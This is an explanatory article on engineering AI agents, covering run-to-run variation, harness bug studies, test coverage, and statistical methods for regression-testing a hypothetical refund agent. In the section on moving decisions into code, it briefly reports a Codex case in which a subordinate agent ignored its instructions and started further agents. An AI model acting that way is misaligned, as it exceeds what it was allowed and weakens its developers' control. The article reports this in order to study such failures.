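# Software engineering for AI agents: testing, versioning, debugging and monitoring systems whose behaviour changes

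## What an agent is as software, and which engineering assumptions it breaks

Software engineering for AI agents is the practice of specifying, testing, versioning, debugging and monitoring software in which a language model decides what to do next. A language model is a program that takes in text and computes how likely each possible fragment of text (a token) is to come next. An AI agent puts such a model in a loop with other software. The model chooses an action, a tool such as a database query or a payment system carries it out, and the result goes back to the model, which chooses again. Agents answer customers, repair code and search for information. Their developers, like other software developers, have to change a system without breaking it. They also face a newer problem, which is that the system can behave differently from one run or month to the next even when nobody has changed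 it.

### The refund agent and its parts

Suppose an online shop runs a support agent that can look up orders, issue refunds and write notes for itself. It needs a person's approval for any refund above $200. A customer reports that a kettle from order 4417 arrived broken. Before the model runs, ordinary code assembles its input: the shop's standing instructions (the prompt), a description of each tool, any relevant notes from earlier conversations, and the customer's message. The model produces text, here a structured request to look up order 4417. Code parses the request, queries the order database and adds the result to the model's input, showing that the order was for one kettle at $180. On the next turn, the model produces a request to refund $180. Code checks that the amount is within the $200 limit and calls the payment system. On the last turn, the model writes a reply to the customer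 and a note for later.

An agent consists of a model, a prompt, tools, a memory and the control code that joins them. The harness is everything except the model. A run's trace is the recorded sequence of its model calls, tool calls, results and costs.

Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, write this loop down as a state machine. At round r the state S contains the customer's goal, the conversation so far, the material from memory, the available tools and the condition of the environment, such as the order database and the clock. The model turns the state into output text Y. The harness parses Y into an action A. The environment returns an observation O, which depends both on the action and on the environment's condition at that moment, and the harness folds all of this into the next state:

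S(r) → Y(r) → A(r) → O(r) → S(r+1)

Any component of the state can change the action, so the agent's behaviour depends on more than the model. If the shop changes its prompt from "refund promptly" to "verify damage first", the same model may ask for a photograph. If the lookup tool starts to report prices in cents, a $180 kettle appears as 18000 and the refund request goes to a supervisor. A note from last week about faulty kettles can change today's decision even if the model, prompt and tools stay the same.

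Results in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) suggest how much the harness matters, although this was not the paper's main subject. The researchers tested three models on the 500 tasks of SWE-Bench-Verified, a benchmark in which an agent must resolve real GitHub issues and automated tests decide whether it succeeded. Devstral-2 solved 63.5% of the tasks in the researchers' own minimal harness and 34.9% in another harness, R2E-Gym. DeepSWE-preview solved 31.4% and 34.4% in the same two. Devstral-2 therefore solved about twice as many tasks as DeepSWE-preview in the first harness, but about the same number in the second. This may be partly because DeepSWE-preview's developers had trained it in R2E-Gym. Whatever the cause, a team that tests a model in one harness and ships it in another has tested a different agent from the one it ships.

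### The engineer's basic terms

A specification states what software should do, such as require approval for any refund above $200. A test runs the software on a chosen case, and an oracle decides whether the outcome was acceptable. The oracle may be a rule, a check of the database afterwards, a person or another language model. A regression is a fall in quality caused by a change to the system, and a regression test reruns old cases after each change to catch regressions. A version is an identified state of the system that engineers can compare with others and return to. Continuous integration automatically builds and tests every change when a developer submits it, so that a failed test can block the change. Monitoring records what the live system does after release.

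These practices rest on five assumptions, all of which are less reliable for agents: the same input gives the same output, someone knows the right answer, engineers can test the parts separately, the program's dependencies don't change, and failures are easy to notice. Engineers seldom state these assumptions because they hold well enough for most programs.

### Why the same input gives different outputs

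A program that totals an order returns the same figure every time, so a test can check for exactly that figure. A language model instead produces a score for each token in a vocabulary of tens or hundreds of thousands. Software converts the scores into probabilities, and a component called the decoder picks a token, usually by a weighted random draw. The chosen token is added to the input and the process repeats. Suppose that when the refund agent's model begins its action, it gives "refund" a probability of 0.52 and "ask" 0.44. About half the runs will issue the refund immediately, and most of the others will ask for a photograph. The two kinds of run then have different inputs, so they diverge further.

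The draw is easy to make repeatable in principle, because it comes from a pseudo-random number generator. Hydari and Iqbal point out that fixing the generator's state, the model, the input and the numerical environment makes the output deterministic. Engineers often use a simpler method. They set the temperature, which governs how strongly the draw favours high-scoring tokens, to 0, so that the decoder always picks the highest-scoring token. According to *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy* (2026), regression suites and other evaluation set-ups rely on this setting for repeatable results, but the same prompt can still yield different text depending on whether the server processes it alone or alongside other requests.

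This happens because computers store fractional numbers with a limited number of digits and round after each addition, so the order of additions can change the result. For example, (0.1 + 10^20) - 10^20 gives 0, but 0.1 + (10^20 - 10^20) gives 0.1. A model server processes many customers' requests together in a batch, and the order of additions depends on the batch size. The same request can therefore produce scores that differ in their last digits depending on how busy the server is. This usually doesn't affect the output, but when two tokens are nearly tied, it can change which one scores higher.

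The clearest demonstration is *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, which the AI company Thinking Machines published in September 2025. The company asked a model about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 agreed for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 of them went on to give his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". The company found that the answers differed because the batches did, and that an identical batch gives an identical result. This contradicts the common explanation that the variation comes from processor cores finishing in an unpredictable order. Once the engineers swapped in routines whose order of addition does not depend on batch size, all 1,000 answers matched. The new routines were slower. In a separate trial on a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 42 seconds with them, after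 some tuning, against 26 seconds without them.

Deterministic serving has since spread. *CoRun* (2026) lists vLLM and SGLang, two open-source serving programs, among the systems that offer it by this method. *Vosti* (2026) explains that, besides fixing the arithmetic, a server has to control the scheduler and the cache, because they determine which tokens and stored intermediate results reach the numerical routines. A company that rents its model from a vendor usually controls none of this. Even with a perfectly repeatable model, two runs could still differ for other reasons. The table adapts Hydari and Iqbal's typology to the refund agent.

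| Where variation enters | Example in the refund agent | What can hold it still |
|---|---|---|
| Token sampling | The decoder draws "ask" in place of "refund" | A fixed random seed, with the same model, input and decoder settings |
| Model serving | Other customers' traffic alters the last digits of the scores | Deterministic routines, on servers that the shop controls |
| Assembly of the input | The memory search returns a different old note | Saving the exact input and using it again |
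| Parsing and control code | A timeout triggers a retry on one run only | Fixed code, validation rules and timing |
| Tools and environment | The order's status has changed since yesterday | Snapshots, or recorded tool results |

*WatchPoint* (2026), a study of agents that write web software, contains a natural experiment on the size of the effect. Two of its configurations differ only in what happens after a first attempt fails, so their first attempts should have the same results. At temperature 0, the first attempt passed in one configuration and failed in the other on 113 of 980 tasks (11.5%). With a second model, this happened on 12.7% of tasks. The comparison does not separate the effect of the server's arithmetic from that of the other sources of variation in the table.

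Bjarnason and colleagues measured the same thing on a larger scale. They ran twelve combinations of model, harness and temperature through a benchmark ten times each, for 60,000 runs in all. The share of tasks that one combination solved varied by between 2.2 and 6.0 percentage points across its ten repetitions, and setting the temperature to 0 never narrowed the spread. Runs on the same task often diverged within the first few percent of their tokens and then followed different strategies. The study used open-weight models from 2025, well behind the current frontier, and the strongest of the three was also the most consistent on individual tasks, so today's best models may vary less. Even so, a two-point gain from a single pass through a benchmark may be luck. An agent has a pass rate, the probability that a run on a given task is acceptable, whereas a conventional function either passes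 a test or fails it.

### Answers, parts, dependencies and quiet failures

A pass rate requires a way to tell acceptable runs from unacceptable ones, which testers call an oracle. Some of the refund agent's requirements are as precise as any program's. The ledger should show one refund of $180, and every refund above $200 should have an approval. It is harder to judge whether the agent should have asked the customer for a photograph. *Beyond Component Testing* (Mirto, D'Agati and colleagues, 2026), a mapping study of 262 papers on validating agents, observes that goals such as "escalate appropriately" are partial and depend on context. Nobody can list the acceptable sequences of actions in advance, so any oracle covers only part of what matters. Checking every possible output is also impossible, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10^94 outputs of just 20 tokens. Inputs are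 equally open-ended. *Agent Engineering* (2025), by LangChain, a company that sells tools for building agents, gives the example of a user who types "do what you did last time but differently".

Testing the parts separately also proves less than it used to. Suppose a customer returns two kettles at $150 each. The $200 approval check works, and its unit test (a test of one small piece of code) passes at $199 and at $201. The refund tool works too. The model requests one refund per kettle. Each request is reasonable on its own, but the shop pays out $300 on a single complaint with no approval. Engineers have always needed integration tests as well as unit tests to check a whole system, and these exercise a limited set of interactions between the parts. In an agent, the model chooses the number and order of the calls while it runs, so the set of interactions has no such limit. Mirto and colleagues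 add that the parts of an agent communicate partly in natural language. A tool's description serves as a contract with the model but has no formal specification, and its meaning can shift without causing an error.

Regression testing compares a system's current behaviour with its earlier behaviour, which is informative only if its surroundings stay the same. A vendor may update the model, the order system may rename a field, and customers may start asking about a product that did not exist when the developers wrote the tests. Memory adds a dependency that most ordinary programs lack, because each note the refund agent writes can become part of the input to later runs. After a thousand conversations, the agent may no longer behave as it did when it passed its tests, even if no file under the developers' control has changed. Behavioural drift is a change over time in how a deployed agent behaves,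 whether or not anyone intended it. According to Mirto and colleagues, such changes make old evidence less reliable, and a claim that was true at release becomes outdated without the system ever failing a release test. Researchers have rarely studied this problem. Of the 262 papers, 105 deal mainly with how agents behave on their tasks and 14 with whether such findings stay valid over time.

When a conventional program hits a missing variable, it crashes with an error message and a line number. Agent developers often suppress such crashes deliberately. *Why (Senior) Engineers Struggle to Build AI Agents* explains that a run might take five minutes and cost $0.50, so a crash at step four of five wastes too much. Instead, the harness passes the error to the model as input and lets it try to recover. This is sensible, but it hides failures. If the payment system times out just after paying,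 the refund agent may try again and pay twice, and the run still ends with a courteous message and no error. LangChain notes that an agent can have "99.99% uptime while still being off the rails and broken".

*Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents* (Ge, Feng and colleagues, 2026) recounts the case of Claude Research, an Anthropic system in which a lead agent delegates searches to several others. Users complained that it missed information that was easy to find. The engineers could not tell whether the cause was poor queries, a poor choice of sources or failing tools until they added tracing to the live system.

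### How errors add up over a long run

These problems get worse as runs get longer. If each step succeeds independently with probability p and nothing repairs errors, a run of n steps succeeds with probability p^n. At 99% reliability per step, about 90% of ten-step runs succeed, but only about 61% of 50-step runs do. For 90% of 50-step runs to succeed, each step would need to be about 99.8% reliable.

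Real agents repair some errors. If the model or the harness corrects half of them, the effective reliability is 99.5% per step and about 78% of 50-step runs succeed. The formula also assumes that errors are independent, which is doubtful. Errors may cluster in a few difficult conversations, which leaves more of the other runs free of errors than the formula predicts. Or the 99% may come from tests of isolated steps with short, tidy inputs, and reliability may be lower at step 40, when the input is long and full of earlier results.

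Coding agents show a similar drop. *Agentic Software* (Cao, 2026) cites EvoClaw, a benchmark by Deng and colleagues in which agents develop a program through a series of changes that build on one another. Across 12 models from before June 2026, scores above 80% on isolated tasks fell to at most 38% in continuous work. This does not confirm the formula, because continuous development is harder for reasons besides accumulated error, but it suggests that success on separate tasks poorly predicts success over a sequence.

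### Where the field comes from and how large it is

Engineers of machine-learning systems faced some of these problems before language-model agents existed. Technical debt is the later maintenance cost of quick design decisions, and in 2015 Sculley and colleagues described its hidden forms in machine-learning systems. Mirto and colleagues draw on that literature in their account of decaying evidence. Hydari and Iqbal connect their tutorial to a newer discussion of "agentic technical debt", which treats variable behaviour as a running cost for the organisation that deploys the agent.

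The programme for agents comes from a survey of agents that fix reported problems in other people's software. In *Agentic Software Issue Resolution with Large Language Models*, Jiang, Lo and Liu (2025) list "Software Engineering for Agentic Systems" among the directions for future work. It should extend testing, debugging, versioning and continuous integration to the whole life of an agent, and supply tools that expose an agent's internal states and feed diagnostic evidence back into training. They argue that the failures they catalogued look open to diagnosis because they recur in recognisable patterns. They suggest borrowing from classical debugging, for example by changing one step of a failed run and executing the rest again. In the survey's 2026 revision, only 26 of 242 papers raise the need for such engineering, while 65 call for better training of specialised models.

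By November 2026 the field had enough work for its own survey. Ge and colleagues found 1,514 eligible studies and based their main analysis on the 355 with evidence of publication or acceptance, nearly all from 2025 and 2026. Of the 570 contributions in these papers, 264 concern testing, 54 maintenance, and 26 requirements, which define what an agent should do. The rest concern architecture and implementation.

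The evidence behind these contributions comes mostly from bounded settings. For 464 of them, the strongest support is a benchmark, controlled experiment, simulation, limited prototype, formal proof or something similar. Only 37 have support from real engineering work or live deployment. The share is even lower for testing, where 230 contributions rely on bounded evidence and 10 have real-world support. No contribution on requirements has evidence from a live deployment. The selection leaves out more than a thousand preprints. When Ge and colleagues sampled 150 studies from outside the selection, testing still ranked first, but its lead was not secure.

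### Whether this is a new discipline

LangChain presents "agent engineering" as a new discipline that combines product thinking, engineering and data science. It changes the usual order of work, because a team tests reasonably, ships, and then learns from live use what it should have tested. LangChain sells a platform for this work and argues from its customers' experience, without measurements. Cao, writing from an investment firm, makes a more theoretical case. Cao argues that people write the decision logic of conventional software before any input arrives, whereas an agent generates it while running, which changes both what engineers study and their role. Cao still presents this as an expansion of software engineering, not a replacement.

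Butler (2026) argues in *Good Agentic Development Looks a Lot Like Good Software Engineering* that practitioners need no new principles. After thousands of jobs with coding agents, Butler attributes erratic results to large, vague tasks with no acceptance criteria or stopping point. The same agents look much more consistent under a tighter workflow. *Agentic Engineering Is Just Everything We Haven't Been Doing* makes a similar argument, with documentation as one of its examples. Conventions that a whole team once had to memorise can now be kept in files that every engineer's agent reads. Both writers use agents to produce software, so their experience is indirect evidence about how to engineer an agent as a product. One difference is that a developer can review a coding agent's change before it ships, whereas the refund agent's $180 payment goes out without review.

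Workflow cannot fully explain erratic behaviour. The tasks in SWE-Bench-Verified are bounded and come with acceptance tests, but results on them varied by several points from run to run. A strict workflow might still catch bad runs before they do harm, which is closer to what Butler recommends.

Mirto and colleagues list assumptions that agents break, but they concede to sceptics that many of the problems are not new. Testers of concurrent and distributed software have long dealt with nondeterminism, and engineers of physical control systems with stale data and changing surroundings. They regard three things as specific to agents, or worse in them: the open-ended choice of actions, the natural-language interfaces, and the memory that alters behaviour as it accumulates. Component tests, interface contracts and change control are still useful for the parts they cover, but they cannot establish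 how a whole run will behave. Much of the dispute therefore depends on how many failures of working agents begin in ordinary code, configuration and missing tests, where existing practices would catch them, and how many begin in the model's choices.

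## Testing the ordinary code around the model

Many faults in agent systems are in deterministic code that ordinary tests can reach. In *Understanding Agent-Reactive Bugs at the Model-Harness Boundary*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) read 3,037 well-discussed bug reports from two coding agents, Codex and Gemini-CLI, and two agent frameworks, LangChain and CrewAI. The steps in every report included a call to a model, but only 255 of the bugs (8.4%) depended on a particular response from it. The rest had other causes, such as network faults. The figure probably understates the model's share of failures, because people file reports about a project's code and may not file one when the model merely makes a poor decision.

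In the 255 cases, the model produced something unusual and the harness handled it badly. In one LangChain report, the model answered with a plain greeting, and the parser, which was written for structured text, stopped with an error. In a CrewAI report, the model left an argument out of a tool call, and the user got an error message instead of an answer. It can be hard to make a model repeat such output, but once developers know what the output was, they can feed it to the harness as often as they like.

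### Code that depends on the model's output

Suppose a customer returns an espresso machine and the refund agent's model requests a refund of "1,250.00". The harness handles the request like this:

```
amount = read_number(request["amount"])
if amount > 200:
    ask_supervisor(request)
else:
    pay(request["amount"])
```

The function `read_number` stops at the first character that is neither a digit nor a decimal point, so it returns 1. Because 1 is below 200, the code skips the supervisor and sends the original text to the payment system, which accepts commas and pays out $1,250 without approval.

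A developer can test for this bug without running a model. A mock (a stand-in that returns a scripted reply) supplies "1,250.00", and the test checks that the harness asked the supervisor. The test gives the same result every time and incurs no model fees. *Automated structural testing of LLM-based agents* (2026) builds on this idea by combining mocked replies with traces and assertions (checks written as code). Developers can then follow the usual "test pyramid", with many quick tests of small parts and a few slow tests of the whole system. The evidence for the method comes from case studies, which do not quantitatively compare it with development without it.

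Xiong, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Complex Agents, Shallow Tests*, define LLM-dependent harness code as the harness statements whose data or control flow depends on the output of a model call. For an agent A,

LDH(A) = { h ∈ H(A) : s → h for some s ∈ S(A) }

Here H(A) is the set of harness statements, S(A) is the set of statements that call a model, and s → h means h depends on s, directly or through other statements. In the refund code, `amount` has a data dependency because the harness computes it from the model's text. The call to `ask_supervisor` also has a control dependency, because the amount determines whether it runs. Code that loads the shop's payment password at start-up has neither.

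### Coverage and mutation scores

Coverage is the share of the code that runs at least once during testing. The refund code has four statements, not counting `else`. A test with the amount "180" runs three of them, so line coverage is 75%. It takes one of the two branches, so branch coverage is 50%.

Code can run during a test without the test checking it properly, so engineers also use mutation scores. A tool makes many copies of the program, each with one small deliberate fault, and runs the tests on every copy. These copies are called mutants. A test kills a mutant if it passes on the original program and fails on the mutant, and the mutation score is the share of mutants killed. One mutant of the refund code replaces `> 200` with `>= 200`. Tests at $199 and $201 cover both branches but don't kill this mutant, because only a refund of exactly $200 exposes the difference. They would also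 miss the bug with the comma. (Testers can mutate an agent's prompts and tools too, which the next section takes up.)

Xiong and colleagues measured coverage and mutation scores for ten open-source agents. Each had at least 10,000 GitHub stars, a recent release and a runnable test suite. To find the LLM-dependent code, their analysis tool starts at each model call. It follows the output through assignments, data fields, function arguments and return values, and into the decisions that depend on them, until it finds no more dependent statements. The tool also has to recognise many vendors' interfaces and the message and tool-call objects that agents use to repackage replies. On average, LLM-dependent code made up 22% of an agent's lines and 32% of its branches.

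| Agent | Purpose | Lines covered | Branches covered | Mutation score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi Code | Coding | 93% | 83% | 71% |
| Roo Code | Coding | 68% | 62% | 61% |
| OpenClaw | General | 57% | 51% | 53% |
| OpenHands | Fixing reported issues | 55% | 53% | 42% |
| Aider | Coding | 54% | 49% | 35% |
| Browser Use | Operating a web browser | 28% | 25% | 25% |
| SWE-agent | Fixing reported issues | 45% | 44% | 24% |
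| PR-Agent | Code review | 27% | 26% | 17% |
| GPT Researcher | Research reports | 11% | 11% | 4% |
| RD-Agent | Data-driven research | 5% | 7% | 4% |
| **Average** | | **44%** | **41%** | **34%** |

All the figures in the table are for LLM-dependent code only. About 38% of the mutants were in code that no test ran, and another 26% were in code that the tests ran without detecting the fault. Developers don't seem to neglect LLM-dependent code more than the rest. Average coverage across the agents' whole codebases was 49% of lines and 37% of branches, so the LLM-dependent code had slightly lower line coverage and slightly higher branch coverage. The typical agent may have weaker tests than these ten, because the study left out projects without a working test suite.

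The researchers also classified 700 randomly chosen branch conditions in the dependent code. The tests exercised every outcome for 26% of them, some outcomes for 25%, and none for 50%. Full coverage was most common among conditions that consult a policy, such as a function that decides whether an action is allowed, at 15 of 30. Only 19% of conditions that compare a value with a size or threshold, such as `amount > 200`, had full coverage, as did 9 of the 51 that handle recovery from errors. If the refund agent resembles these projects, its approval limit and the code that decides what to do after a payment times out probably lack thorough tests.

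### Why these tests are hard to write

The timeout code takes more setup to test than the $200 limit, which needs little more than an amount. The mock must return a refund request with all the fields the harness expects, and the conversation must already contain the order lookup. Each tool result must match the request it answers, and the simulated payment system must time out at the right moment. If any of this is wrong, the run may fail before it reaches the code under test.

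Live agents can break the same rules. Chen and colleagues describe a long Gemini-CLI session that stopped with an error because the number of tool results did not match the number of tool calls. Every later message produced the same error, so the user could not continue the session.

Xiong and colleagues call these requirements agent-harness contracts. They cover the structure of messages, the state the agent must be in, and the order of exchanges between its parts. All ten agents use mocks extensively, which Xiong and colleagues note agrees with Tangent, a 2026 study by Pan, Stennett and colleagues of how developers test agent applications. However, mocks don't automatically satisfy the contracts. Kimi Code's developers wrote reusable helpers that build valid model replies, along with fake models that play out whole exchanges and local servers that imitate a vendor's. A developer can then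 write a new test by changing one detail of a working setup. OpenClaw has about five times as much code as Kimi Code and about four times as many tests, but its mocks are less organised, so its developers often have to rebuild the setup for each new test.

### Generating tests from contracts

HarnessTester, by the same researchers, uses a language model to write these tests. It finds LLM-dependent code that no existing test runs, prompts the model to write a test that would reach it, runs the test and has the model improve it. To help with contracts, it instructs the model to build realistic replies, tool calls and histories, and to vary them to trigger different behaviour. The model can also request the definition of any class or function in the agent's code. For example, if the code under test expects a `Refund` object, the model can look up which fields it needs.

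HarnessTester had two hours per project and used GPT-5-mini as its model. It raised line coverage of the dependent code by an average of 26 percentage points and branch coverage by 25. Its gain in line coverage was 76% larger than that of the best general-purpose test generator for each agent.

They then tested whether HarnessTester could find real bugs. They collected 250 bugs that developers had already fixed in the ten agents' dependent code and that no test had exposed at the time. They told each generator which function or class contained the bug, but not what the bug was. A bug counted as found if the generated test failed on the old version and passed on the fixed one, and a manual review confirmed that the test had exposed that bug. Even with the locations given, HarnessTester found only 43 of the 250 (17%), at a cost of $1.80 per bug found. The general-purpose generators, one for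 each programming language, found 2. HarnessTester without its contract support found 15, so the contracts account for most of its advantage. Seven more of its tests failed on the old version and passed on the fixed one but turned out to be false alarms. One of them left a required field out of a tool call and checked that the harness could handle it.

HarnessTester found 122 bugs in current versions of the agents, counted after the researchers checked the failures by hand. It tested a sample of 100 functions per codebase. Of the 122 bugs, 88 were new, and developers had confirmed 69 of those by the time the researchers submitted the paper. The researchers could not report another 11, which were in Roo Code, because its developers had archived the repository.

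One of the new bugs was in Browser Use, an agent that saves a history of its actions to a file and should mask any passwords or other secrets in it. The masking code handled text inside a list but skipped lists inside other lists, so a secret stored there was saved unmasked, with no error. The generated test exposed the bug by placing a made-up token in a nested list, wrapping it in a valid action and history, saving the file and searching it for the token. The developers have since fixed the bug.

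*LogicHunter* (2026) applies a related idea to frameworks such as LangChain. It reads the type declarations and data schemas in the framework's code and uses them to build valid but unusual inputs.

### What developers choose to test

*An Empirical Study of Testing Practices in Open Source AI Agent Frameworks* (Hasan, Li and colleagues, 2025) examined the unit tests of 39 frameworks and 439 applications. Over 70% of the testing effort went to deterministic parts such as tools and workflows, and less than 5% to the part where the model plans. Only about 1% of the tests involved prompts. Together with the low coverage that Xiong and colleagues found, these figures suggest that the harness is undertested even though most tests target it. Developers usually deal with varying output by loosening familiar checks, for example by testing whether a reply contains an expected item instead of comparing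 the whole text. They rarely use tools designed for varying output, such as DeepEval (around 1%).

In *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Quality Assurance Practices and Gaps* (2026), Dai, Openja and colleagues reviewed 157 open-source agent projects with at least 100 GitHub stars. Of these, 137 had conventional tests, 95 had security or safety tests, and 78 had evaluations, benchmarks or adversarial tests. Only 8 tested for attacks such as prompt injection, in which text from a web page or file steers the agent away from what its user wants. In *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026), Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury report that only 7–8% of individual tests in open-source agent projects deal with security, performance, resilience and similar requirements. The two findings can both be true because a project needs only one security or safety test to be counted among the 95.

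Dai and colleagues also found that 152 of the 157 projects offered several ways to perform similar actions, so a check on one might not cover another. For example, the refund agent might enforce its $200 limit in customer chats but not in a nightly job that processes returns. Dai and colleagues recommend attaching each control to the action it protects, so that it applies whichever interface the request comes through, and writing a test that fails if someone removes the control. Such a test would kill the mutant that lacks the approval check.

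These studies can count only what developers put in public repositories. A company may test its prompts on private customer conversations, have staff try each release by hand, or rely on controls at the model vendor, and none of this would appear in the counts. The number of tests is also only a rough guide to effort, since one evaluation with a live model can test a prompt more thoroughly than a hundred unit tests. The counts may also overstate protection, because Dai and colleagues recorded whether a safeguard or test was present but didn't measure whether it worked in use. Their sample contains many coding and browser agents, so it may not represent customer-service agents like the shop's.

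### Whether the model chooses well

A test that mocks the model's reply cannot show whether the real model would have given a good one. Ge and colleagues point out the same limit in software that forces tool calls into a valid format, since a well-formed call can still go to the wrong tool or contain the wrong argument. Suppose a customer has two recent orders, 4417 and 4471, and complains about the first, but the model requests a $180 refund on the second. The harness parses the request correctly, applies the refund limit and pays, and every test of that code passes. Higher code coverage would not help because it does not capture which tools an agent selects or how it reasons, as Huo and colleagues note. They add that there is no accepted standard for when an agent's tests are sufficient.

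Developers can move some of these decisions into code. In one Codex report, a subordinate agent ignored its instructions and started further agents, which did the same. Chen and colleagues found that users often ask for a safeguard in the harness in such cases, while developers may blame the model. Ordinary code could limit how many agents can start one another, and developers could test that limit with a scripted reply. The shop could similarly require the order number in a refund request to match the one in the customer's complaint. A rule for when a customer must send a photograph would be much harder to write, so the shop would have to test that decision with the real model.

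## Testing behaviour that varies from run to run

A test with the real model may give a different result each time. Suppose the refund agent handles a complaint about a broken kettle acceptably in 90% of runs. If the shop runs 20 tests with the same pass rate once each, all 20 will pass only about 12% of the time, even when nobody has changed the agent. Developers of ordinary software call such tests flaky and try to fix or remove them. Mirto and colleagues argue that people testing agents have to work out how much variation is acceptable.

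Setting the model's temperature to 0 leaves much of the variation between runs and can also change how well the agent performs. In Bjarnason and colleagues' minimal harness, DeepSWE-preview's score fell from 31.4% at its recommended temperature of 1.0 to 20.4% at 0.

### From single runs to a pass rate

The shop needs to know whether the agent's pass rate has fallen by more than it will tolerate. Suppose the old version passes 90% of runs on the kettle complaint, and the shop doesn't want to release a version that passes only 80%. It runs the new version 100 times and reports a regression if 16 or more runs fail. If the new version still passes 90% of runs, the test has about a 4% chance of reporting a regression anyway, which is its false-alarm rate. If the pass rate has dropped to 80%, the test has an 87% chance of detecting the drop, which is its power. Lowering the cut-off to 14 failures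 would raise the power to 95%, but also the false-alarm rate to 12%.

A confidence interval shows how precisely the runs measure the pass rate. A 95% interval comes from a method that captures the true rate in about 95% of repeated experiments. If 45 of 50 runs pass, Wilson's method, which suits small samples, gives a 95% interval of 79% to 96%, so the true rate could be well below the observed 90%.

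*AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026), an open-source framework for regression-testing agents, turns such intervals into three verdicts. If the minimum acceptable pass rate is 85%, the verdict is "pass" when the whole interval is at or above 85%, "fail" when the whole interval is below it, and "inconclusive" otherwise. Passing 45 out of 50 runs is inconclusive, and so is passing 90 out of 100 (83% to 94%). With 180 out of 200, the interval is 85.1% to 93.4%, and the agent passes.

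AgentAssay reports a regression between two versions only if the difference is statistically significant and the observed fall is at least as large as the smallest fall that matters to the team. This stops trivial differences from blocking a release, but it makes the test less sensitive than the paper's theorem states. If the threshold is 10 points and the true fall is exactly 10, the observed fall will be under 10 about half the time, however many runs the shop pays for. The test's power therefore can't exceed about 50%, well below the theorem's 90%. The shop could avoid this by requiring an observed fall of only 5 points while still paying for enough runs to detect a fall of 10.

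### How many runs a comparison takes

The 100-run test treats the old version's 90% as known. That is reasonable if the shop has thousands of earlier runs from the same conditions. Otherwise it has to estimate both pass rates, and each version needs about this many runs:

n = (z_α + z_β)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two pass rates. The z terms come from the normal distribution and equal 1.645 for a false-alarm rate of 5% and 1.282 for a power of 90%. For a fall from 90% to 80%, the formula gives 8.56 × 0.25 / 0.01, or about 214 runs per version. Bhardwaj gives 109 runs for the same fall, which is close to the number needed when the baseline pass rate is already known, but about half the number needed per version when comparing two versions.

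| What the shop wants to detect | Runs needed |
|---|---|
| A fall from 90% to 80%, with the old rate known | About 100 |
| A fall from 90% to 80%, with both rates estimated | About 214 per version |
| A fall from 90% to 85%, with both rates estimated | About 745 per version |
| A fall from 90% to 80% on any one of 50 tasks | About 478 per version on each task |

The last row is higher because each additional test is another chance for a false alarm. If the shop tests 50 tasks separately at a 5% false-alarm rate, an unchanged agent will set off at least one alarm 92% of the time. AgentAssay uses the Holm–Bonferroni correction, which tests the smallest of the 50 p-values against a limit of 5%/50, the next smallest against 5%/49, and so on. The shop could instead test the average over all 50 tasks, which takes far fewer runs but may miss a collapse on a single task.

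Pass rates are a poor way to rule out rare, serious errors. To show with 95% confidence that the agent refunds the wrong customer in fewer than 1 in 1,000 runs, the shop would need about 3,000 runs with no such errors. A check in ordinary code would cost less than those runs.

Researchers who compare agents on benchmarks also need many runs. Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that detecting a two-point improvement with 80% power takes about nine full passes through their 500 tasks for each agent, and a one-point improvement takes 36. Few studies repeat their runs this often. Li and Storhaug (2026), in *Reproducible, Explainable, and Effective Evaluations of Agentic AI for Software Engineering*, reviewed 18 conference papers and name two that averaged repeated runs. *A Matter of TASTE* (2026), a paper on improving agent benchmarks, gives its success rates without error bars. Li and Storhaug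 worry about the cost of repetition and suggest that researchers publish their traces, so that others can compare agents without rerunning them. Researchers may learn from traces why two agents differ, but they can't tell from one trace per task how often the difference would recur.

*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes a comparison in which one configuration led another by 0.054, and by 0.300 on a single task. Each configuration had run only once, so nobody had measured how much either varied between runs. A small p-value (the probability of a difference at least this large arising by chance) would not have made up for that missing measurement.

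### Stopping when the evidence is strong enough

The shop doesn't have to choose the number of runs in advance. In the 1940s the statistician Abraham Wald developed the sequential probability ratio test (SPRT), which updates a score after every run. The score compares how likely the results are at a pass rate of 80% with how likely they are at 90%.

A failure is twice as likely at an 80% pass rate as at 90%, so each failure adds the natural logarithm of 2, or 0.693, to the score. A pass is slightly less likely at 80%, so each pass subtracts 0.118. For a 5% false-alarm rate and 90% power, the shop reports a regression when the score rises to ln(0.90/0.05) = 2.89 and accepts the new version when the score falls to ln(0.10/0.95) = −2.25.

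If two of the first ten runs fail, the score is 0.44 and testing continues. Twenty passes in a row end the test in the agent's favour, while five failures in the first nine runs end it the other way. On average, the score falls by 0.037 per run if the true pass rate is 90% and rises by 0.044 if it is 80%. In both cases the test takes about 54 runs on average, roughly half as many as the fixed test against a known baseline. (Bhardwaj gives 34 for the agent that has regressed, but the formula in the same paper also gives about 54.)

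The saving in runs is smaller when the true pass rate lies between the two rates. Near 85%, a test takes about 80 runs on average, and some take much longer, so teams set a cap. Bhardwaj recommends 30 runs per test for routine checks, which should be enough to detect a fall in the pass rate of 15 percentage points or more. In the refund example, many tests would reach that cap without a verdict.

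Stopping the runs early is safe only with a statistical test designed for it. An engineer who computes an ordinary p-value after every run and stops once it drops below 5% will get false alarms far more than 5% of the time, because each check is another chance to catch an unlucky streak. *Statistically Valid Post-Training Hyperparameter Selection* (2026) describes an alternative, the e-value, which can be thought of as the winnings from a bet.

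Suppose the engineer starts with $1 and bets that the agent has got worse. Each failure doubles the money, and each pass reduces it by one ninth. If the agent still passes 90% of runs, the money stays the same on average (0.1 × 2 + 0.9 × 8/9 = 1), and the chance that it ever reaches $20 is at most 1 in 20. The engineer can therefore check after every run, stop for any reason, and report a regression if the money has reached $20.

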